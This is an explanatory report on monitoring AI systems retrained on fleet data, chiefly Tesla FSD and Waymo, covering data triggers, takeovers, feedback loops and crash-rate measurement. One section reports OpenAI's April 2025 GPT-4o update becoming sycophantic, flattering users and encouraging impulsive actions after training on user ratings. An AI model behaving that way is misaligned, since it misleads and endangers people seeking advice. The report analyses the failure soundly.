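# Monitoring deployed AI systems that are retrained on data from their own fleets

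## What fleet-trained systems are and how their training loop works

A fleet-trained system is an AI system whose developer trains later versions on data that its deployed units have recorded. The fleet is the full set of those units, for example every car that runs the same driving software. Cars are the clearest case because they carry cameras, encounter situations that no test engineer planned, and can download new software overnight. Two American companies have published a fair amount about how they do this. Tesla sells cars with a driver-assistance product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis.

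Developers train on fleet data because the hard cases in driving are uncommon, and a large fleet encounters far more of them than a test team will. But any new version may cause harm that its predecessor did not. Developers and their regulators then have the difficult job of detecting that harm from whatever records the fleet produces, preferably before the next version is released.

### One turn of the loop

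Suppose a car's software handles tunnel exits badly. The engineers want more pictures of tunnel exits, and the fleet drives past them every day, but nobody can upload and sort everything the cameras see. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, describes a solution. The engineers collect a small set of examples, perhaps a hundred or a thousand, some showing tunnel exits and some not. They feed these through the driving network that the cars already run and use the output of one of its inner layers, such as the second to last, to train a trigger, a small classifier that scores how likely a scene is to be a tunnel exit. The trigger needs little computation because the driving network has already done the intensive image processing, and the company can send it to the cars without changing the driving software.

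On the road, the trigger scores what the cameras record. If the score passes a threshold, the car keeps the clip and uploads it over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, along with details such as the time of day, the type of road, the speed and the braking. The engineers can add conditions, such as accepting at most one clip every 30 minutes, or only clips from cars whose driver has just switched the automation off. According to the patent, a new trigger for cobblestone streets could start gathering images within minutes.

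A patent describes what a company wants to protect, which may differ from what it does in practice, but other accounts of Tesla's practice match the patent. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, an explainer from an electronics distributor, describes how a bicycle mounted on a car confused the network. Tesla requested similar scenes from the fleet, and labellers sorted them into real bicycles, bicycles behind a car, bicycles on top of a car, and none of these.

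Labelling means marking what a clip contains, or how the car ought to have driven. Tesla automates some of this work and has people do the rest. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, told Inside Autonomous Vehicles that a pipeline takes data from the fleet and computes the labels in a data centre. Reuters reported in May 2026, from interviews with nine former labellers and a former engineer, that hundreds of workers in a Utah office annotate good and bad driving and report problems to engineers. Four of the former employees said that managers often started new labelling projects after a news report or social-media post showed FSD making a mistake, so the choice of what to fix depends partly on which failures become public.

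The engineers then train a new model on the enlarged data set, which can include data from outside the fleet. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that Tesla also trained the image-processing part of its November 2026 version on millions of internet videos.

Testing comes next, much of it offline, on recorded or simulated scenes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop simulation. In open-loop simulation, the developer replays a recording, and the other traffic moves exactly as it did originally, whatever the tested software does. In closed-loop simulation, the other road users react to what the software does, such as swerving or stopping hard. Waymo relies on closed-loop simulation at large scale. Its newest simulator can start from a real event and continue it with model-generated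 camera and lidar images (Waymo, 2026).

A developer can also test a new model in shadow mode, where it runs on cars in ordinary use and receives live sensor data but doesn't control the car. Engineers compare what it would have done with what the driver or the current software did. Arrow describes Tesla sending its retrained network to the fleet this way in the bicycle case. Shadow mode tests the model in varied conditions on real roads without adding risk. But as with a replayed recording, the model's choices don't affect what happens next. If it would have braked and the car did not, the test can't show whether the vehicle behind would have stopped in time.

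In the last step, the developer sends the fleet a release, which is one fixed version of the software. Developers often stage the release, sending it to a small group first. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, gives 21 November 2026 as the start date for Tesla's early-access customers, with a wide release planned for December. The loop then begins again as the cars drive on the new software and the triggers pick out new clips.

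Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes much the same cycle for robotaxis. An AI model that Waymo calls the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains on them, checks the result in simulation and deploys it only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo once trained mostly on human-driven miles, but its driverless miles now far exceed those, so the software learns more and more from situations that its earlier versions got into.

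### Frozen between releases

The process described so far is batch retraining, in which the developer gathers data, trains a model, freezes its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and ships it. Every car on that release runs the same network until the next download. Under continuous learning, the parameters keep changing during use, so two cars that were identical in January might drive differently in February, and neither would be running a network that the developer had tested.

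As of 2026, fleet-trained systems are usually retrained in batches. Waymo's training cycle ends with a reviewed version, and Tesla's ends with a numbered version. Tesla credits the fleet as the source of training examples and rare events in its FSD v14.3 notes, which Tesla North reproduces in *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026).

Other industries do something similar. Since 2022, Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, has advised hospitals to train its sepsis-warning model on their own patients' records before using it. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that it had trained an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its ChatGPT assistant, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rating contains much less information than a clip from eight cameras, and it records what pleased the user, which may not be what helped them.

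Some peripheral features do learn while the car is in use. Nedelea reports that with FSD v15, if a driver twice overrides the car's slowing for a particular speed camera, the car follows that preference afterwards. The navigation also uses routes that other Teslas have taken, for now only at the start and end of a trip. These features look more like stored settings and map data than retraining of the driving network. Still, two cars with the same version number can now behave differently at the same speed camera, so the version number alone is no longer enough to determine what the software was doing.

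The notes issued with a new version number can also repeat old items. Tesla issued the notes to v14.3.1 and v14.3.8 more than four months apart, but both open with the same five items, word for word (Tessie, *Version 2026.2.9.7*, 2026; Tessie, *Version 2026.26.6.5*, 2026). An outsider would learn little from those items about what had changed between the two versions.

### Who notices a failure

How a failure is discovered depends heavily on whether a person is supervising the system. The industry describes supervision using levels defined by the standards body SAE International. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses the same levels in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes. Under the order, a Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time in some circumstances, but the human driver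 must stay fully engaged throughout. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits, such as a city or a type of weather, and the people inside are passengers. NHTSA calls systems at Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems". Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over on request, is very rare on the road, and Level 5, which would work everywhere, does not yet exist.

Waymo's taxis are Level 4, while FSD is Level 2. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission for European approval, stresses that the level describes how responsibility is divided, not technical ability. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved FSD in 2026, states that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

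At Level 2, the driver is the safety measure and very often the only witness when the system fails. Two former Tesla employees described clips to Reuters in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk and the driver took over at the last second. Reuters did not see the clips. An event like that produces no crash, police report or insurance claim, so Tesla knows about it only if a trigger captured the clip and somebody watched it.

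A Level 2 crash rate therefore measures the software and the driver together. Tesla attributes its low collision figures to this combination, including the driver's ability to take over. That seems a reasonable account of safety today, but it makes the software harder to monitor, because the software could get worse while the crash rate stayed flat if drivers caught the extra errors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising is monotonous, that attention fades and that many drivers trust these systems too much. Drivers might therefore become less watchful even as a new release makes fewer errors.

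At Level 4 no driver is there to correct the mistake. Unless another layer of software or another road user prevents the failure, the people who notice it are passengers, pedestrians, police officers and the company itself. Waymo feeds comments from riders and local communities into its loop alongside the Critic's findings. Waymo argues that without a strong Critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework", but it builds the Critic and the driving software from the same underlying model. A blind spot in that model could affect both, which is a good reason to want comments from people as well.

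### The problem for monitoring

An incident is an event that caused harm or could have, and which events count depends on the stated definition. NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A near miss in a crosswalk is therefore not a crash, though a broader definition of incident would include it.

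Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven with the system engaged. A count of incidents means little without it. By Tesla's figures, North American cars with its current hardware drove about 422 million miles on FSD in 2024 and 1.9 billion in 2025. If the risk per mile had stayed the same, the number of crashes would have risen to about four and a half times its 2024 level. The share of those miles driven away from highways also rose, from 32% to 37%, which Tesla attributes to version 13, a major release at the end of 2024. The new software changed where people used the system, and city streets carry different risks from highways. Outsiders often lack even the total mileage, since US companies must report crashes but not miles. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

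A signal is a pattern in the data that suggests a new or increased harm and warrants investigation, but it does not prove a cause. For example, if complaints arrive about cars on one release failing to stop at railway crossings, the new software may be at fault. But perhaps more owners have begun using the software on rural roads, or a widely shared video has prompted people to report an existing problem.

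Rare harms are hard to find before release. In about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, IIHS counted 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, or roughly one every 780,000 miles. Tesla's engineering fleet drove just over 793,000 FSD miles in Europe with no collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. The comparison is loose because the roads and definitions differ and Tesla's cars had trained drivers, but at Waymo's rate, a test of that length would be expected to produce about one crash of any kind. A specific fault, such as failing to detect a stopped school bus in low sun, may be far rarer, so a clean test is weak evidence that the system doesn't have it.

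New releases can also introduce faults while fixing old ones. Two former employees told Reuters that each FSD update before Tesla's June 2025 robotaxi launch in Austin improved some driving behaviours and worsened others. Screens in the Utah office showed the miles between driver interventions, and one labeller recalled the figure going up and down "like the stock market".

Clinical trials enrol too few patients to reveal rare side effects, so manufacturers and regulators keep monitoring drugs after they go on sale, which is called pharmacovigilance. A drug ordinarily stays the same, so they can combine reports from several years. By contrast, FSD v14.3 began reaching cars in early April 2026, v14.3.8 in late August and v15 in November. Pooling reports from all three releases may hide a fault introduced in August, but separating them may leave too few reports to judge each release.

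## How retraining on fleet data can create harms and hide them

A fleet's recordings are a biased sample of what its cars did. Each car discards most of what its cameras see, drivers cut some failures short, and the developer labels only part of the data it receives. The developer then trains the next release on this sample. That release changes how the cars behave and how people use them, which changes the data for the release after it. Researchers and regulators have measured some of these effects, while others are supported only by argument or simulation.

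### Failures that no trigger saves

Which clips a car saves depends on its triggers. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (2026) suggests recording around emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters. Those triggers suit near misses, but a car that drives steadily past a stopped school bus when no child steps out may not set off any of them, so the company may never see the footage.

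Developers used to record large amounts of driving and select the useful parts later in a data centre. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) describes making that selection in the vehicle, which saves storage and transmission because most driving is routine. But engineers who learn of a new kind of failure in June can't search for it in data discarded in May. The trigger in Tesla's patent builds on the driving network, so it will probably also struggle to tell apart kinds of scene that the network itself barely distinguishes.

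The best measurement of such a gap in crash data comes from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a memo on the agency's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance product. Tesla received crash data largely when an explosive safety device had fired, such as an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner, and then only if the car had a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record, but that figure covers all makes of car and leaves out crashes in which only other devices fired, so it doesn't measure the share of crashes Tesla missed. NHTSA did find Autopilot crashes that the cars had never reported to Tesla.

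The evidence is weaker for failures that don't cause a crash. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses Waymo taxis that illegally passed school buses in Austin, Texas. He argues that the dozens of known videos are "the tip of an iceberg" because many districts have no enforcement cameras on their buses. This is plausible, but he is inferring it without footage from those districts.

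*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a small example to show how much damage a filtered record can do. The example is easiest to follow as a story about loans. A lender learns whether people repay only if it approves them. Suppose everyone would repay, and 90% of applicants are type −1 and 10% are type +1. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which can be anything from 0 to some maximum. The model scores each applicant as θ times their type and treats a higher score as a higher chance of repayment. The lender approves applicants who score zero or more.

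With any positive θ, the lender approves only type +1. All of these loans are repaid, so retraining on them pushes θ to its maximum. If the lender had repayment data for every applicant, the best θ would be 0, because a positive θ makes the model underestimate the chance of repayment for the 90% who would also have repaid. One round of retraining therefore moves θ as far as possible from its best value, even though no applicant changed their behaviour.

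The model is deliberately crude, so the example shows that this can happen, not that it is common. As a remedy, the same paper proposes keeping the rejected applications and training against the worst plausible outcome for each. In a simulated lending market, this worked almost as well as training with every outcome known. But it requires the application forms of the people the lender rejected, and a car that deletes a clip keeps no comparable record.

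### Failures that a driver interrupts

A takeover occurs when a human resumes control, whether or not the software prompted it. A timely takeover keeps a failure out of the crash records.

Waymo tried to measure the collisions its safety drivers had prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles. For each takeover, Waymo fed the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data into a simulator and let the same software version keep driving for a few seconds. When the simulated car overlapped with another road user, Waymo replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

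More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. Even so, the researchers counted 47 contacts, of which 18 really happened and 29 occurred only in simulation. Counting only the real contacts would have left out about three in five.

An analyst with only the crash record would also have misjudged where the software had trouble, concluding that the main problem was other drivers' tailgating. Of the 18 real contacts, 14 were another vehicle hitting the back of a Waymo, and only one was an angled collision, such as a crash between a turning car and one going straight. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 14 were angled. The figures depend on Waymo's private models of human reactions and describe software from 2019, but they directly measure how takeovers can distort a crash record.

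Customers are not trained operators, and they do not always step in. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA examined 109 crashes in which the car hit something in its path and the agency could determine when the hazard became visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Because this sample includes only crashes, it can't show how often other drivers prevented one. Waymo's simulated contacts have the opposite limitation, since each one began with a driver stepping in.

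### Which failures get attention

Once clips arrive, managers decide what to work on. Five of the former Tesla employees Reuters interviewed in 2026 said clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. One said cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 miles an hour after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Another described a car driving 60 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone.

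Other failures drew a quick response. After a social-media video showed sunlight bouncing off a passenger's watch, blinding a camera and shutting FSD down, Tesla began a project on glare. Five former labellers described teams that worked on school buses. Three employees described a group, known informally as the "trauma team", that had special permission to review footage of near misses with pedestrians. Three said the Utah labelling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, and worked mainly on making that launch go smoothly.

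Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026) cites Tesla's earlier position that FSD requires active supervision and has a better safety record per mile than human drivers. Neither point is about how Tesla ranks the failures it knows about.

These interviews are reasonable evidence of what managers assigned but poor evidence of how often FSD fails, because labellers saw only the clips they were given, and a trigger may have selected many of those because something had gone wrong. The interviews also don't prove that the low priority made speeding worse. Managers could reasonably put a near miss with a child ahead of a car doing 40 in a 35 zone. But this process would tend to leave speeding uncorrected, because drivers who have chosen a fast mode probably won't take over when the car goes fast,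 so a trigger based on takeovers would rarely fire.

### Retraining as a feedback loop

Filtering biases the data, and so do people outside the company when they change their behavior in response to the software. Reuters notes research showing that motorists often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe. If a release handles a junction badly, drivers may switch it off there, and the fleet will then return fewer examples of that failure.

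*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard mathematics for this kind of loop. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises while model θ is in use. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, meaning the size of model θ's error on a data point Z. If θₜ is the current model, retraining chooses the next one as follows:

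θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Each retraining fits a new model to data that the previous model helped produce. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it generates returns the same model.

Retraining is sure to settle at such a point if ε < γ/β. The three quantities are:

- ε, the sensitivity. If the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution shifts by at most ε times that distance. The shift is measured as the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves.
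- γ, the strong convexity. The loss curves upwards at least this steeply around its minimum, so there is one clear best fit.
- β, the smoothness. The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

Retraining any two starting models once each multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the gap keeps shrinking, and every starting point leads to the same stable model. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may never settle if any one of the assumptions fails.

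The simplest case has a single parameter. Let θ be how far above the speed limit the software drives, in miles an hour. Suppose it learns by copying the average speed in the fleet's clips, and that this average is a + eθ. Here a is how much people would speed without any influence from the software, and e is the share of the software's own speeding that passes into the clips, perhaps because drivers get used to it. With squared error as the loss, the best fit is the average, so

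θₜ₊₁ = a + eθₜ

At a stable point, θ = a + eθ, so θ = a/(1 − e). Each round of retraining multiplies the difference from that point by e, so the sequence settles when e is between −1 and 1. This agrees with the general condition, because γ and β are both 1 for squared error with the conventional factor of ½, and ε = |e|. The table shows the first five releases when a = 1 and the first model does not speed.

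| e | θ in successive releases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | settles at about 0.67 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | alternates for ever |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | grows without limit |

In the first row, the loop settles at twice the speeding that people would have produced on their own. An offline test wouldn't reveal this, because at the stable point the software copies its data perfectly and so has a measured error of zero.

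*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result from a simulated recommendation system. The model started out unbiased, but each recommendation shifted the user's chance of responding to the item by 20%. After roughly 10,000 steps of use and retraining, the model's estimates of what users really liked settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for another. By then the model was predicting users' behavior, which no longer matched their interests.

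Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more hopeful. Developers often add a penalty, called regularisation, that shrinks a model's predictions. In Hardt's linear case, a penalty of strength δ makes retraining settle whenever e is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can make it settle even when feedback is strong. The developer can also calculate e from two successive updates. In the table's first row, the model moves by 1 and then by 0.5, so e = 0.5/1 = 0.5. This calculation works only if nothing else changes between releases, which is unlikely for a fleet that is growing and moving into new cities.

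It is unclear how far the theory applies to driving. It assumes strongly convex losses, which driving networks do not have, although *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without that assumption if the data respond to the model in a somewhat different way. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining can quickly become unstable when the data jump in response to a small change in the model, as they might if drivers stopped watching the road once the software seemed good enough. These papers use assumed or simulated feedback, and Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated credit market. The argument for feedback through users in driving fleets is well developed, but it still lacks a measured value of e.

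### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public example of user feedback pushing a model in a harmful direction is a chatbot update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusts its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this addition, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

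Before release, offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on those results and later called this "the wrong call". Its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure, so the test relied partly on the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the problem.

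The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The public had noticed too, and several journalists who wanted to cover the story had already contacted Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI.

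OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes no experiment that removed only the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. The episode shows that a model can get worse while its average user ratings look fine. OpenAI also observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in that setting, and testing did not yet account for the change in use.

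### A new release breaks something, and another repairs it

In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to stop them blocking priority vehicles such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this before the change. Waymo does not attribute the fault to its training data, and an engineer rewriting code by hand could have caused a similar one. The case shows how changing one part of a system can make another part dangerous.

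The Waymo case also illustrates the benefits that the loop's defenders describe. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a continuous cycle of collection and retraining that progressively improves both the model and the data set. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, within days of the wide rollout. In October engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles with the same correction, and nobody had to take a car to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

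The repair may have been incomplete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and its lawyer wrote that five came after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place, according to a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The rollout had only begun that day, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software. The rollout's timing can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Retraining the driving network would not have corrected the worker's mistake.

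In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Most of the incidents could fall after 17 November even if the rate had dropped, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair was finished, while the period afterwards may have covered most of a year. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate dropped without the incident count and the mileage on each side of that date.

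Developers can reduce the risk of breaking old abilities by retraining on old data alongside the new corrections, as *DriveFoundry* (2026) does, but this protects only the abilities that the old data cover.

### When incidents become training data

Developers want to train on every failure they find. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes Tesla using newly collected cases both to extend its labelled data and to update the tests that later versions must pass. This helps stop known faults from returning, but it also makes the tests increasingly similar to the training data. Passing them is then weaker evidence that the system can handle cases unlike those already collected.

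A fleet might have 100 failures per million miles of a kind that its triggers record and 100 of a kind that they miss. If the developer trains on the recorded failures, the next release might cut that kind to 50 while the unrecorded kind rises to 120. Recorded failures would then have fallen by 50%, but total failures by only 15%, from 200 to 170. If the unrecorded kind had instead risen to 160, the fleet would have become more dangerous, with 210 total failures, while its dashboard showed the same 50% improvement.

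Schwall and colleagues at Waymo recognised part of this problem in 2020. They replayed the 2019 takeovers with the software that had been running at the time, because the latest version had benefited from those same takeovers and might have given misleading results. They did not measure how large the distortion would have been, and the idea that unmonitored failures lag behind monitored ones still rests mostly on argument.

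Public demonstrations can have a similar problem. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters that before the company showed its Cybercab prototypes at a film studio in October 2024, staff drove the planned route every night for weeks, and labellers spent hundreds of hours annotating its kerbs and road markings. A smooth ride on that route was therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform on other roads. Developers can keep some incidents out of training so that they remain a fair test, but then they can't train on those known failures, even though doing so might fix them.

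## Choosing what to count and recording use by software version

It is safer for a developer to write down which crashes it will count, and what it will compare them with, before a release goes out. A developer that makes these choices after seeing the data can make almost any release look good. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which countable harm to look for, and over what period. For a driving fleet, the question might be how many crashes that trigger an airbag happen in the first 60 days among cars on the August release, driving on city streets with the system engaged.

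It is easy to forget to fix the measurement period in advance. The trade site EVWire reports that Tesla claimed a 5.2-times improvement for FSD in Europe after 65 million kilometres and a 4.1-times improvement after 102 million. Early ratios often change this way as crashes accumulate, but a company that had not fixed its period could have stopped counting when the figure was better.

### Which events count

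Under NHTSA's definition, a car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post, the crash counts because the robotaxi contributed to it. Somebody has to notice such a crash and judge whether the robotaxi contributed. Tesla instead uses sensors for its statistics. It counts a major collision when an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, and a minor one when no restraint fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

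The sensor rule is consistent, but it can miss collisions with people on foot. If a car weighing 1,900 kg hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two briefly move together, the car slows by about 2 km/h. Unless a restraint fires, this collision is neither major nor minor under the rule, even if the pedestrian dies. Tesla acknowledges that national fatality records include "difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types". A monitoring plan therefore needs a separate category for any contact with a person outside a vehicle, however little it slows the car.

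The plan must also define what counts as one event. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025, but estimated that those entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The same problem arises for a fleet if a network failure strands 30 robotaxis at once. An engineer looking for causes would count one incident, although an ambulance driver might have encountered several of the stranded cars.

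Counting minor collisions as well as major ones shows a change sooner, but it can hide changes in the outcomes that matter most. From January to October 2025, North American cars on FSD had 382 major collisions and 1,153 minor ones, by Tesla's count, so including the minor ones gives an analyst four times as many events. But about 72% of the crashes in NHTSA's 2023 sample of police reports involved only property damage, so injuries could rise noticeably while the rate for all crashes barely moved. It is better to record each outcome separately (a person struck, an injury, an airbag deployment, a tow, damage only) than to record only whether a crash was "serious".

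### How recently the system was driving

Drivers often take over shortly before a crash, so crash counts need a rule for how recently the software must have been active. Tesla includes a crash if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla explains that drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control, and that the system sometimes switches itself off just before impact. NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds and also covers failed attempts to switch the system on.

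Suppose a hypothetical fleet had 100 crashes in which the system was active at some point in the last minute. In 60 of them it was still active at impact. In 20 the driver had taken over within the last five seconds, in 12 between five and 30 seconds before, and in 8 earlier than that. Counting only crashes with the system active at impact gives 60, Tesla's five-second window gives 80, and NHTSA's 30-second window gives 92, or 15% more than Tesla's. The real difference could be larger or smaller, and Tesla could show it by publishing its count under both windows.

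Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that a five-second window is too short because drivers can take much longer to respond to an unexpected danger. A longer window also includes crashes that had nothing to do with the software, but a rough calculation suggests that this effect is usually small. At 30 miles an hour, the extra 25 seconds cover about a fifth of a mile. If drivers switch the system off once every ten miles, the longer window adds about 2% more driving, all of it manual. On busy city streets, manually driven Teslas have about twice FSD's rate of major collisions, so ordinary manual driving would add about 4% to the count. An increase of 15% would need another explanation. The software might be handing over cars already in trouble, or drivers might take over most often where any driver would be at risk.

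The window matters even more when an analyst compares releases. Suppose the old release alerts drivers to a hazard four seconds before impact, and the new one alerts them eight seconds before. If drivers take over at the alert but still crash, a five-second count includes the crashes under the old release and excludes those under the new one, so the new release looks safer even if it prevented no crashes. The developer can avoid this by storing, for every crash, the number of seconds between the software last having control and the impact, so that analysts can apply any window.

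### What to divide by

Miles driven with the system engaged are the usual unit of exposure, and people who disagree about much else want regulators to have them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, told NHTSA that crash data are of limited use without vehicle numbers or mileage. IIHS asked the agency to require standardised mileage reports. Senators Markey and Blumenthal also asked for mileage, along with fleet size, road type and operating conditions, in a letter published in June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA had already decided in May to keep its order unchanged, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

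Miles are a poor denominator for some harms. A car can pass a stopped school bus illegally only if it meets one, so violations per mile will fall in July, when schools are closed, even if the software doesn't change. The number of stopped buses the fleet encountered is a better denominator. However, the software can affect how often some events, such as lane changes, happen. Tesla counted 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes on FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a rate about 100 times higher. Part of that gap could come from FSD changing lanes more often when the road is clear. A release that made many more easy lane changes would lower its collision rate per lane change without preventing any collisions. Reporting the rate per mile as well would reveal this.

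### How a falling rate can hide a worse release

Even a correct mileage total can mislead if it mixes easy and difficult roads. In this invented example, each release drives 100 million miles.

| | Old release: crashes / million miles | Old rate | New release: crashes / million miles | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 10 / 50 | 0.20 | 20 / 80 | 0.25 |
| City | 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 24 / 20 | 1.20 |
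| All roads | 60 / 100 | 0.60 | 44 / 100 | 0.44 |

The overall rate falls by 27%, yet the highway rate rises by 25% and the city rate by 20%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Crashes became less common overall only because drivers moved from city streets, where crashes are frequent, to highways, where they are rare.

To remove the effect of the move, the analyst calculates how many crashes the old release would have had on the new release's roads. At the old rates, 80 million highway miles would produce 16 crashes and 20 million city miles would produce 20, for a total of 36. The new release had 44, or 22% more. With so few crashes, the increase could be due to chance, but the apparent improvement of 27% is misleading either way.

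A change in road mix can also hide an improvement. According to Tesla, FSD's overall rate of major collisions fell by 20%, from 0.25 to 0.20 per million miles, between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Drivers were using it more on city streets by then, and with the 2024 mix of roads the fall would have been 26%. The highway rate rose by 17%, but the 2024 highway rate was based on only 29 crashes, so Tesla reasonably treats the rise as inconclusive.

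### What to compare with

The right comparison depends on the question. To find out whether people are safer with the system than without it, a regulator would compare it with human drivers in similar cars on similar roads. To find out whether a new release introduced a fault, an engineer would compare it with the previous release on the same roads, preferably in the same weeks. A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, FSD's rate of major collisions on busy city streets could rise by half, from 0.38 to 0.57 per million miles, and still be well below the 0.76 for manually driven Teslas.

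Tesla's best-known figures use a much broader comparison. On its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, Tesla advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions" and five times fewer away from highways. It calculates the benchmark, a US average, by dividing the total miles driven by all American vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing.

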